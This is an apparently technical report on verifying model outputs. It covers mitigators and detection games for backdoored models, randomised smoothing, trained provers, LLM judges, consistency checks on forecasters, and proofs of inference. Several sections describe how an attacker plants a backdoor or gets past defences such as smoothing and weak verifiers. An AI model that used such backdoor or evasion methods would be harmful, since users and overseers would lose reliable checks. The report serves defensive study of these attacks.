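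The guarantee requires P to be accurate on average and the true labels to have a certain structure, such as being close to a linear function of the input. The user can check P's average accuracy by testing it on random labelled examples. She generally has to assume the structure of the labels, though in some cases a few labelled examples are enough to test this as well. The attacker has no control over this structure unless he also supplies the data on which the user tests the model.

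### Yes/no functions made of a few parities

Goldwasser and colleagues give a global mitigator for yes/no functions of n bits, when all inputs are equally likely. It is convenient to write the bits and the answers as 1 and −1. A parity is then the product of the bits in a fixed set of positions, and every function f is a weighted sum of parities. The weight of a parity s is c(s) from the analysis of the linearity test, which is f's rate of agreement with s minus its rate of disagreement. For example, the function that is −1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both −1 equals

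1/2 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 − x₁x₂/2.

A function is Fourier-heavy if each of its weights is either 0 or at least some threshold τ in absolute value. In the example, τ is 1/2. Functions that depend on only a few of their bits are Fourier-heavy, and so are shallow decision trees. The mitigator has three steps:

1. Query P to find the parities with large weights in P. The list must include every parity whose weight is at least 2τ/3 and none whose weight is below τ/2.
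2. Estimate the weight of each listed parity from labelled examples, without using P.
3. Return the model that computes the weighted sum and outputs its sign.

There are 2^n parities, far too many to test separately, so step 1 uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. The algorithm goes through the bit positions one at a time and groups the parities by which of the positions processed so far they contain. It estimates the sum of the squared weights in each group by querying P on pairs of inputs that agree in the remaining positions, and drops the groups where the sum is too small. Since the squared weights of all the parities add up to 1, at most about 4/τ² groups remain after each position.

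The attacker can influence the result only through the list in step 1, and every accurate P leads to the same list. Suppose P and f each differ from the true labels on at most a fraction δ of inputs. The squared differences between P's weights and f's then sum to at most 16δ, so no single weight differs by more than 4√δ. If δ is at most (τ/12)², no weight differs by more than τ/3. Every parity in f then has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in P, and every other parity has a weight of at most τ/3. The list therefore contains exactly the parities in f, whatever else the attacker did.

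The condition on δ is severe. If f has degree log₂ n, so that each of its parities involves at most log₂ n positions, its nonzero weights are at least 2/n. For n = 100 this gives τ = 0.02, so P may be wrong on at most 2.8 inputs in a million. To confirm this with 95% confidence, the user would need to test P on about 1.1 million labelled examples and find no errors. The labels must also match f this closely, which is unrealistic if people supply them.

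The condition seems stricter than necessary for yes/no models. Goldwasser and colleagues derive it from a theorem about real-valued models, where an attacker can delete a parity of weight τ while adding a mean squared error of only τ². In a yes/no model, the attacker would have to change many more answers to do this. If P and f differ on a fraction 2δ of inputs, each weight changes by at most 4δ, so the same argument works whenever δ is at most τ/12. In the example, this limit is one input in 600, and about 1,800 examples are enough to confirm it.

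The mitigator mainly saves computing time. Known methods for learning functions of degree log n from random examples take time that grows as n^(log n), which is about 2 × 10^13 for n = 100. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists, even for functions that depend on only log n of their bits. The mitigator runs in polynomial time because it can choose its queries to P. It still needs many labeled examples for step 2. With τ = 0.02, f can contain up to 2,500 parities, and estimating all their weights well enough to add only 1% to the mean squared error takes about 250,000 examples.

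### Nearly linear labels

For models that output a number, Goldwasser and colleagues give local mitigators. Each input is a list of n real numbers, drawn uniformly from a bounded convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). The basic version assumes the true labels are close to an affine function f (a linear function plus a constant).

The usual corrector for a linear function draws a random u and computes P(u) + P(x − u). Here x − u may lie outside the region, where P's accuracy is unknown. If the region is a ball, n = 100 and x is halfway between the centre and the surface, this happens about 99% of the time. Even when x − u is inside the region, its distribution depends on x. The corrector for Gaussian inputs solves this problem by shrinking x towards the origin.

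The mitigator instead draws two points on a line through x:

1. Draw u uniformly from the region.
2. Extend the line from x through u to the edge of the region, and let t be its length.
3. Draw a random number w between 0 and 1. Let v be the point on the line at distance t · w^(1/n) from x.

Like u, the point v is uniform over the whole region. In a thin cone that runs from its tip at x to the edge of the region, a fraction (a/t)^n of the volume lies within distance a of x. A uniformly random point in the cone must therefore be that close with probability (a/t)^n, and step 3 gives v this probability. Choosing v uniformly along the line would instead put half the queries within distance t/2 of x, where only 1/1,024 of the cone's volume lies when n = 10. An attacker could corrupt that part with little effect on P's average accuracy.

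Along the line, f changes at a constant rate. If u and v are at distances a and b from x, then

f(x) = (a · f(v) − b · f(u)) / (a − b).

Suppose a = 0.9, b = 0.6, f(u) = 4.8 and f(v) = 4.2. The formula gives (3.78 − 2.88)/0.3 = 3. If P's answers are off by 0.01 in opposite directions, the result is off by 0.05, because extrapolating from two nearby points to a more distant one magnifies errors.

This growth is worse in high dimensions, where nearly all the volume is far from x. For n = 100, half the points drawn lie between 98.6% and 99.7% of the way from x to the edge, so u and v are usually very close together. The mitigator discards pairs that could multiply an error by more than about 9n. Each pair has at least a 1/8 chance of being kept. The mitigator then returns the median of the remaining pairs' results, which is reliable as long as P is badly wrong on fewer than half of those pairs.

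The theorem requires both P and f to be within η/20n of the true labels on all but a fraction δ of inputs, where δ is at most 1%. The mitigator's output is then within η of f(x) for every x, including any that the attacker chose. With 4,800 pairs, the probability of failure is about one in a million, regardless of n. The mitigator itself uses no labelled examples.

Suppose a model P estimates house prices from 100 numbers, and the user wants to be sure that each repaired estimate is within $10,000 of f. P must then be within $5 of the true price for 99% of houses, and the prices must follow a linear formula equally closely, which they don't in any real housing market. Confirming the 1% error rate also takes about 300 labelled examples, and since f has only 101 coefficients, the user could probably fit f herself with that many. The mitigator saves labels only when n, the number of inputs,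 is much larger, but the accuracy requirement is then even stricter.

The attacker can also still choose where the output falls within η of f(x). The user can limit this influence by adding a random offset to the output and rounding down to a multiple of, say, 10η. The attacker's choice then changes the probability of any result by at most about 10%, but the output may be off by as much as 11η.

An improved mitigator removes the attacker's influence on the average output. It assumes that the true labels equal f plus independent random noise, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. It compares P with true labels at random points to estimate the bias that the attacker introduced, then subtracts that bias. The expected output is then exactly f(x), although the attacker can still make the outputs more variable. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the error grows more slowly,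 from η/n to η/n^(1/10), when n is large enough. The formula in their theorem requires n to exceed 10^51, so only the removal of bias matters in practice.

### Polynomial labels

If f is a polynomial of degree d, the mitigator draws d + 1 points on a line through x and interpolates, as Lipton's corrector does over finite fields. Each point must again be uniform over the region, so the mitigator draws the points' distances from x at random instead of spacing them evenly. It repeats this on many lines and returns the median of the results.

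The fraction δ of inputs on which P or f misses the true label can be at most 1/(20d). All d + 1 answers on a line are then good with probability at least 4/5. The chance that two of the points are too close together for reliable interpolation is at most 1/6. On average, therefore, at least 19/30 of the lines give a good estimate. For d = 2, about 390 lines, or 1,170 queries, reduce the chance of a bad median to one in a million.

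To return an answer within η of f(x), the mitigator needs P and f to be within

η / (4(80nd²)^d)

of the true labels on the remaining inputs. (The formal theorem prints this factor upside down, but its proof and the algorithm use the form given here.) For n = 10 and d = 2, the divisor is about 4 × 10^7. A house price model would need to be accurate to about a fortieth of a cent for the repaired estimates to be within $10,000.

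This is far better than the factor of about 10^120 for the approximate polynomial tester by Arora and his co-authors, and double-precision arithmetic can easily handle a loss of eight digits. However, that tester works for inputs from an unknown distribution, while the mitigator requires inputs known to be uniform over a given region.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable if the output must be close to the true function. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this with two polynomials on the unit ball. One is 0 everywhere, and the other is (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), where d is even and |x| is the distance from the centre. They differ by 1 at the centre, but in high dimensions nearly all of the ball's volume is close to its surface, where the second polynomial is also almost 0. In 100 dimensions with d = 4, they differ by less than 0.01 on 99.5% of the ball.

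If P returns 0 everywhere, it is an accurate model of either polynomial, so no mitigator can determine from P alone whether the answer at the centre should be 0 or 1. In general, an error of n^(−d/4) at typical points can become an error of about 1/2 at the centre, so the loss must grow at least as fast as n^(d/4). According to Goldwasser and colleagues, a slightly longer argument shows that labelled examples don't avoid the problem, because they almost never come from near the centre.

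### When repair is no cheaper than retraining

All these mitigators assume that the inputs have a known, uniform distribution. A mitigator that worked for every distribution would be of little use, as Goldwasser and colleagues show with a theorem that Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009. Suppose such a mitigator exists and P gives the true label for every input. A user without P could collect a large enough set of labelled examples and run the mitigator as if that set contained all possible inputs, looking up the answer in the set whenever the mitigator queried P. The result would be accurate on the set and therefore, by standard results in learning theory, on new inputs too. She would have trained a model without P in about the same time as the repair.

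This argument fails if the mitigator only has to work for uniformly distributed inputs, because a finite set of examples is not uniform over the whole domain. For example, cryptographers believe that learning a parity from random examples with noisy labels is infeasible, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the parity easily if it can query a model that is right often enough.

A uniform distribution doesn't help if the labels are unrelated to one another, as in the table of coin flips that has no checker. A query to P is then about as useful as a random labelled example. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a learner can replace a mitigator's k examples and q queries with a number of examples proportional to k + q.

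### Why random noise around the input is not enough

Randomised smoothing is a simpler black-box defence. The user queries P on many copies of her input, each with random noise added, and takes a majority vote or an average of the answers. Researchers developed it against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that an honestly trained model makes a mistake. If P is right at most points near x, smoothing gives the right answer at x even if P is wrong there.

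An attacker who supplies the model can make this condition false by corrupting P everywhere in a small region around the point x where he wants a wrong answer. In high dimensions this barely lowers P's average accuracy. With 100 dimensions, a ball with half the domain's radius contains less than one part in 10^30 of the domain's volume. The mitigators avoid this attack because each of their queries, taken alone, is uniform over the domain and so rarely falls in the corrupted region.

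In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues showed that smoothing can neutralise a backdoor if the user knows a limit on how much the attacker changes an input, because she can then add noise slightly larger than that limit. But an attacker who knows what noise she will use can prepare a backdoor that requires a larger change. Adding enough noise to neutralise that backdoor might also make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

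Smoothing does have the advantage of requiring only that the labels stay the same under small changes to the input, not that they follow a linear function or a polynomial. That requirement is plausible for photographs, for instance. Smoothing has also worked well in practice against adversarial examples. As of October 2026, there appear to be no published experiments with any of the mitigators on trained models, and no later work that extends them to other kinds of labels. Collins and colleagues did not test smoothing on their backdoored models either.

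### Detecting a trigger at random

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a different problem, in which the user has the model's full description and wants to know whether a particular input triggers a backdoor. They define it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class.
2. Chance draws an input x, the trigger, from the distribution.
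3. The attacker chooses a function P from the same class that differs from f at x but on at most a fraction δ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a fresh random input, or P and the trigger x, with equal probability. She must say which.

The trigger x is chosen at random, so the attacker's method has to work for most possible triggers. If the attacker could choose x, a backdoor would be too easy to hide.

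A defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability close to 1 exactly when δ is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of labels.

She learns a new function from the labels that the suspect model gives to about 1/(5δ) random inputs. A sample this small has at least an 80% chance of missing every input on which P differs from f, so the new function is likely to predict f(x) instead of P(x). She repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the model if its answer on x differs from the vote. With enough repetitions, she fails with probability at most about 15δ times the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is 100 and δ is one in a million, this bound is about 0.15%.

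The same method works in polynomial time if the class has an efficient learning algorithm. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that a circuit can be obfuscated so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent circuits it came from. The attacker's circuit differs from the honest one on a single input, and the defender can't detect the change even though she has the complete circuit and that input.

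Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Suppose the inputs are uniform strings of bits and the tree has at most 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. Now suppose f and P differ on x. If x reached leaves at depth 20 or less in both, f and P would differ on every input that shares the bits checked along those two paths. These inputs make up at least 2^(−40) of all inputs, which is more than δ allows if δ is below 2^(−40). At least one of the two leaves must then be deeper than 20, and since x is random, it is almost certainly the one in P. The defender therefore only has to run P on x once and reject if the leaf is deeper than 20.

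Goldwasser and colleagues point out that in their own model of mitigation, the attacker can choose x but not the distribution, whereas in the game the attacker chooses the distribution and x is random. A defender in the game must also, in effect, work out the honest function's exact answer at x, while a mitigator only needs to return a canonical label and allows for some noise in the true ones. The negative result for circuits therefore doesn't rule out mitigators, which rely on structure in the true labels. The mitigator's guarantee is more relevant to the bank, because loan applicants can choose what to write in their applications.

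## Checking the outputs of language models

The mitigators for backdoored models work only if the true labels follow a known mathematical pattern. A language model accepts almost any text as input, so no single pattern covers everything people ask of it. Whether a user can check its answers depends on the task.

### Three conditions

The classical tools rely on three conditions:

1. *A defined right answer.* There is a function f, or at least a precise rule for which outputs count as right.
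2. *An identity or a certificate.* Something connects f(x) to facts that are easier to check, such as the values of f at other inputs or a short proof.
3. *Accurate queries.* The tool queries the model P only on inputs from a distribution on which the user knows that P's error rate δ is low.

A self-corrector needs all three. A self-tester needs the first two and provides evidence for the third. A checker that reads a certificate also needs only the first two, because it doesn't depend on P's answers to other queries.

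The third condition is easy to overlook with language models. A benchmark score estimates δ only for questions like those in the benchmark, and a corrector's queries may be very different from those questions. The table applies the conditions to six tasks.

| Task | Right answer | Identity or certificate | Accurate queries | What a user can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Defined | Identities, and certificates for some functions | Yes, if δ is low on random numbers | Checker, self-tester, self-corrector |
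| Code with a formal specification | Defined | A test of each output, or a proof about the code | Not needed | Checker |
| Formal proof | Defined | The proof | Not needed | Checker |
| Forecasting | Known only after the event | Laws of probability, which leave most answers open | Unknown for new kinds of question | Consistency checks, without a guarantee |
| Translation | Not defined | None | No suitable queries | Human grading of samples |
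| Whether a plan is safe | Defined only for written rules | Proofs about those rules | No suitable queries | Checker for the written rules |

### Arithmetic and code

Suppose a language model multiplies numbers modulo 10,000 and is right on 95% of random pairs. The corrector for products splits both numbers and makes four queries, so each trial has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. A majority vote of 21 trials, which takes 84 queries, is then wrong at most about once in 1,000 uses. Each query needs a new conversation, because otherwise earlier queries could affect the model's answer.

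The user has to measure the 95% on uniformly random pairs, 81% of which consist of two four-digit numbers. The model may do better on the short numbers common in ordinary text, but the corrector rarely sends it those, even if the user only wants to know 17 · 6. A calculator is more reliable and uses less computation. The method would be useful for functions that have such an identity and take a lot of computation, but people seldom ask language models to compute them.

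When a language model writes code, the user can treat the code, rather than the model, as the program P to be checked. The code is usually static and runs on her own computer, which is the situation Blum and Kannan had in mind. If the specification requires it to sort a list, a checker can confirm after each run that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. This check catches every wrong output, even if the model deliberately put the fault in the code.

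The check covers only what is in the specification, so a program that sorts correctly but also sends the list to an outside server would pass. Most people request code in ordinary language, so the first condition fails until somebody writes a precise specification. A check on each run detects an error only when it occurs. To rule out errors in advance, the user needs a proof about the code, which she can ask the model to supply.

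### Formal proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a relatively small component called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The proof is a certificate, like the witness that a certifying algorithm returns. The kernel never queries the language model that wrote the proof, so the check doesn't depend on how the model found it or how often the model failed beforehand.

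The kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to judge whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. A carelessly stated theorem that uses this subtraction may be true for a trivial reason. Lean also lets users add axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof, so a reader has to check which axioms a proof uses.

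*LLM2Cert* (2026) applies this approach to certificates that a language model proposes. The system has a fixed list of conditions for each task, and its designers proved once, in Lean, that any certificate that meets them establishes the desired property. For each candidate, the system tests every condition with either a Lean proof or an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas involving arithmetic can be satisfied. It keeps the candidate and the conditions fixed while it searches for proofs, so it can't succeed by proving something easier. A fault in the SMT solver could still make the system accept a bad certificate, and such solvers are much larger programs than Lean's kernel.

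When an AI-generated mathematical result has a formal proof, readers need to examine the theorem's statement, definitions and axioms. A result argued in ordinary language could contain an error at any step, so a mathematician has to check the whole argument.

If a model finds no proof, the user learns nothing about whether the statement is true. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-complete. As with satisfiability, nobody knows an efficient way to check a program's answer that no such proof exists.

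### Models trained to prove their answers

Most models aren't trained to return a certificate with each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose to train them to do so. They start with a verifier V, a short program that a person writes for one particular function f. V receives an input x and the model's answer y, may question the model over several rounds, and then accepts or rejects. It must satisfy two conditions:

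- *Completeness.* There is an honest prover that convinces V of f(x) for every x.
- *Soundness.* If y is not f(x), no prover can convince V with probability greater than a small number s.

Soundness is a worst-case guarantee. It holds for every input and every prover, including one that has unlimited computing power and access to V's code. The prover's answers may also depend on earlier questions, so P doesn't have to be static.

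The ability to produce proofs is only an average-case property. Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the probability that it convinces V of its own answer on a random input. If this probability is 96% and s is 1%, the model must be right on at least 95% of inputs. More importantly, the user learns for which inputs she can trust the model's answer. As with a classical checker, V has to be more efficient than the honest prover.

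A classical checker can query P only for values of f, but in this approach a model can also learn to answer whatever other questions a proof requires. In principle, the definition therefore covers every yes/no problem in PSPACE, including proving that a formula is unsatisfiable. However, the known honest provers for such problems take exponential time, and a model would have to learn to replace them.

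Amit and colleagues tested the idea on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. As in the earlier example with 252 and 198, the proof consists of two coefficients. For 46 and 39, the model should answer 1 and give the coefficients −11 and 13, because −11 · 46 + 13 · 39 = 1. V checks that the answer divides both numbers and equals the sum. It never accepts a wrong answer, so s is 0. The model must write its answer before the coefficients.

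They trained small transformers (the type of neural network used in language models) with 6.3 million parameters and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training method | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then feedback from V | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

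In the third method, the model generated its own answers and proofs, and training reinforced only those that V accepted. This method needs no example proofs, but it works only if the model can already prove some answers. It was also slow, taking four million iterations and more than a month.

In the fourth method, the training examples included the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, which the model writes out before the coefficients. A model that only imitated those steps would have failed on pairs that need more of them, but the trained models proved more answers than such a model could. Each run took about 75 minutes.

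With the best method, about 960 of every 1,000 answers come with a valid proof. Of the other 40, about 26 are right and 14 are wrong. V rejects all 40, so the user loses some right answers but never accepts a wrong one.

Euclid's algorithm computes both the answer and the proof, so this task doesn't need a neural network, and the experiment only tests whether a network can learn to produce proofs. So far, each function needs its own verifier and trained model. For harder functions, there may be no efficient way to generate example proofs. Amit and colleagues suggest generating a proof first and then constructing a problem to match it, but they warn that a model might learn patterns specific to the generator instead of a general method.

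Long proofs are also harder to learn. In one analysis, the number of training examples sufficient to guarantee a given level of verifiability grows with the square of the proof's length. The analysis makes simplifying assumptions about training that generally don't hold for deep networks.

A later version of the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025). By then, training with feedback from a verifier had become common under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", which Amit and her co-authors regard as an implementation of their method. But this training usually compares the model's answers with known ones, and a user who later asks a new question gets no proof that the answer is correct. The training can raise average accuracy without showing her which answers are right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as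 Interactive Proof* (2026) also distinguishes verifiers that help to train a model from verifiers that check each answer it gives.

### When the verifier is another model or a person

For many tasks, nobody can write a verifier with proven soundness. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies systems in which the verifier is also a trained network. In practice, developers often ask a second language model whether an answer is right.

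Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how often this fails. They gave maths problems to models of various sizes and asked an OpenAI model to judge each solution without seeing the correct answer. When GPT-4o mini judged solutions to school-level problems, it accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model, which had 0.5 billion parameters. A model with 14 billion parameters gave fewer wrong answers, but GPT-4o mini accepted 55% of them.

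A stronger verifier accepts fewer wrong answers but can reject more right ones. On harder problems, a model with 7 billion parameters was wrong 39% of the time. As the verifier, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of these errors, so about 16% of all answers were both wrong and accepted. GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of the errors but rejected 46% of all answers, including roughly one in seven of the right ones.

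Rajput and colleagues also used the verifier's rejections to retrain a model over several rounds. The error rate estimated by the verifier stayed near 3%, while the true rate among the delivered answers varied between 14% and 32%. They ran this experiment with only one random seed, but the gap is far too large to be due to the choice of seed.

A language model used as a verifier has no soundness guarantee, and repeating the check doesn't provide one. Repetition works for Freivalds' test because each trial catches a wrong matrix product with probability at least 1/2, whatever happened in earlier trials. A persuasive but wrong solution, however, may mislead a language model every time.

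*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* extends the theory of interactive proofs to a person who questions a model and may misjudge its answers. It drops the assumption that rounds of questioning are independent, but the strength of its guarantee depends on how reliable the person is.

### Forecasting and consistency checks

When a user needs a forecast, they can't check it against the outcome, because the event hasn't happened yet. Even afterwards, one outcome doesn't establish whether a forecast of 70% gave the right probability. Researchers therefore score forecasters over many questions, usually with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

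When outcomes aren't available, researchers can still test whether a model's answers agree with one another. This is the closest equivalent of self-testing for such tasks. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses rules of the form "if several inputs have a certain relation, their correct answers must have a matching relation." For example, a team's probability of winning a tournament can't exceed its probability of surviving the group stage. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but doesn't show which.

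They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. In 200,000 random positions of this kind, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

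Random testing underestimates how many such failures an adversary could find. Fluri and colleagues searched for bad positions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the worst cases found so far, and found up to nine times as many serious failures as with random positions.

Language models did much worse on forecasting. The next table gives the share of "strong" violations, meaning those above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

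| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts that can only rise or only fall over time do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities satisfy Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test. Instructing GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite reduced strong violations of the first rule from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations in the rewording test rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

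Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. They also tested a smaller model that predicts human rights violations from the facts of a case. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, it reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

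Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the forecasting tests to ten rules and measured all violations on one scale. They treat a model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculate how much profit a trader could guarantee, whatever happens. If p and q are the model's probabilities for an event and its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

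−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, this is about 0.01, which they use as the threshold for failing a check. With p = 0.89 and q = 0.01, it is about 0.057. The sum of each pair differs from 1 by 0.1, but the error matters more when one of the probabilities is close to 0.

The researchers tested eight language models in several configurations, mostly with 5,000 groups of related questions each. More consistent forecasters generally had better Brier scores. The correlation between consistency and Brier score was above 0.9 for some rules about conditional probability, while other rules gave little information about accuracy. Such a correlation helps to compare forecasters before the outcomes are known, but it doesn't bound any forecaster's error rate.

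The same researchers tried to use consistency to improve forecasts, which is the closest they came to self-correction. Their system asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers until a trader could no longer profit from them. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the system optimised for, but not on other rules, and they did not become more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, so that researchers can later compare the consistency of forecasts with the outcomes.

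### Why consistent forecasts can be wrong

A forecaster that treated a novel set in 2030 as fact would answer 100% if an event happens in the novel and 0% if it doesn't. Its probabilities would obey all ten rules, because the novel's events are consistent with each other, but they would have no connection with the real future. Similarly, a program that returns 3x instead of 2x passes every linearity test.

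For linear functions modulo n, the user can rule out such a program with a single known value, f(1). The laws of probability rule out far less. Twenty unrelated yes/no questions have 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations of outcomes, and a forecaster that assigns probability 1 to any one of them is consistent. Even if the user learns the outcomes of 19 questions, she cannot infer the twentieth from consistency alone. This is the same problem as having many generators, except that no rule relates them here.

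A real model also passes only some of its checks. The linearity rule is a robust characterisation, but nobody has proved that the rules of probability are. If they aren't, a model could pass most of the sampled checks and still be far from every consistent forecaster, because each check compares only a few closely related questions.

Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that a model that passes their checks may still contain errors. A failed check is much stronger evidence against a model than a pass is in its favour.

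### Translation and the safety of plans

Translation fails the first condition because a sentence can have many good translations. "You are late" becomes "tu es en retard" or "vous êtes en retard" in French, depending on who is speaking to whom. The common test of translating the text back and comparing it with the original is unreliable, because a system that returns every text unchanged passes and a good translator often fails by choosing a different wording. Self-correction isn't currently possible either, because there is no known way to recover the translation of one sentence from translations of random, unrelated sentences.

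Bilingual readers can estimate δ by their own standard by grading a random sample of translations, but the estimate is little help in judging the translation of the particular contract or medical leaflet a user needs.

Judging whether a plan is safe is harder, because its effects depend on the world outside the text. Labels are also hard to collect, because a user who abandons every plan that the model calls unsafe never learns whether those warnings were right. Fluri and his co-authors describe the same problem with predictions that a suspect will reoffend, which nobody can verify if the suspect is in jail.

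A user can still check a plan against precise rules. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a way to do this for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Each step has formal conditions that must hold before and after it. Lean's kernel checks these conditions and combines them into a certificate for the whole sequence.

For example, a rule might allow a bank transfer only if the account holder has approved it. The kernel can confirm that a plan contains no transfer without a recorded approval. But if a language model created that record by misreading an email, the certificate will be valid even though the transfer is unauthorised. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* does not claim to verify such facts about the world, which would require a formal description of the world. Its certificates list the assumptions so a person or a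 program can reject them. Such rules can prevent specific harms, but a plan that obeys all of them may still be unsafe in a way they don't cover.

### Voting over samples from one prompt

Users often ask a language model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Unlike a self-corrector, this method queries the model P only at the input x, so it can't correct an error that P usually makes there. If P gives the same wrong answer in 70% of samples and the right one in 30%, the majority answer among 21 independent samples is wrong about 97% of the time.

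Voting does help if the wrong answers differ from one another. If seven different wrong answers each have probability 10%, a right answer with probability 30% will usually be the most common of the 21. Rewording the question doesn't fix a mistake that the model repeats, because every version still asks about x. A model that has learned something false about a historical event, or has a backdoor that a certain topic triggers, may give the same wrong answer to every version.

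A user can treat disagreement among answers as a warning instead of choosing the most common answer. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested this on a language model with about 3 billion parameters that Apple offers to app developers and that runs on the user's device. The model's stated confidence was almost always near 99%, whether or not its answer was right. When a question contained a false premise, such as the existence of something that doesn't exist, the model confidently made up an answer 69% of the time.

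One system drew five samples for each question and withheld the answer if the samples disagreed too much. On 76 questions with false premises, this reduced confident made-up answers from 75.0% to 2.6%. On 103 ordinary factual questions, accuracy among the answers given rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but the system answered only 28.2% of the questions.

The model alone got 44 of the 103 questions right and 59 wrong. With the five-sample rule, it answered 29 and got 24 right. The rule blocked 54 wrong answers, but it also blocked 20 right ones and required five times as much computation. The other five wrong answers got through because the samples agreed on them.

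Unlike a checker, the five-sample rule has no guarantee that holds for every program, because a model that always repeats the same wrong answer passes every time. Pandey and colleagues tested the rule on one model whose errors were accidental, but an attacker who supplied the model could easily make its wrong answers consistent.

### Proving that a particular model produced an answer

Some recent systems instead prove that a server ran the model it advertised. *Neural Interactive Proofs* distinguishes such a "proof of inference" from a proof that the answer is correct. In this report's notation, a proof of inference establishes that y = P(x), while a checker tests whether y = f(x). If a backdoor in P causes a wrong answer, the proof of inference is still valid, because P did produce that answer.

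*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one such system. The server first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short string that prevents it from changing them later. For each prompt, it then proves that those weights produced exactly the text it returned. The proof also covers the random choices during sampling, which depend on a seed that the server can't choose freely.

For Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, which is 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text. The proof costs about 6 cents to produce, is about 135 megabytes, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

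Exact proofs require exact arithmetic, so Sable runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version's most probable next token matches the original model's at 86.3% of positions, so a user who has tested the original has to test this version separately. Sable's proofs also reveal some information about the weights, so Sable is mainly suitable for models whose weights are already public. Solberg compares it with FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights and produces much smaller proofs, but by default proves only one token at a time.

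Proofs of inference can support the classical tools, although they don't establish that an answer is right. A self-test is useful only if P stays the same afterwards, and a user normally can't confirm this when P runs on someone else's server. With a commitment to the weights and a proof for each answer, she knows that the model she tested is the one that answered, and that its output depended only on the prompt and the seed.

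Proving every answer may take too much computation, so a user could request proofs for a random sample after receiving the answers. If the server used another model for 1% of the answers, 300 proofs would have about a 95% chance of revealing this. She would still need a proof for any single answer that matters to her.
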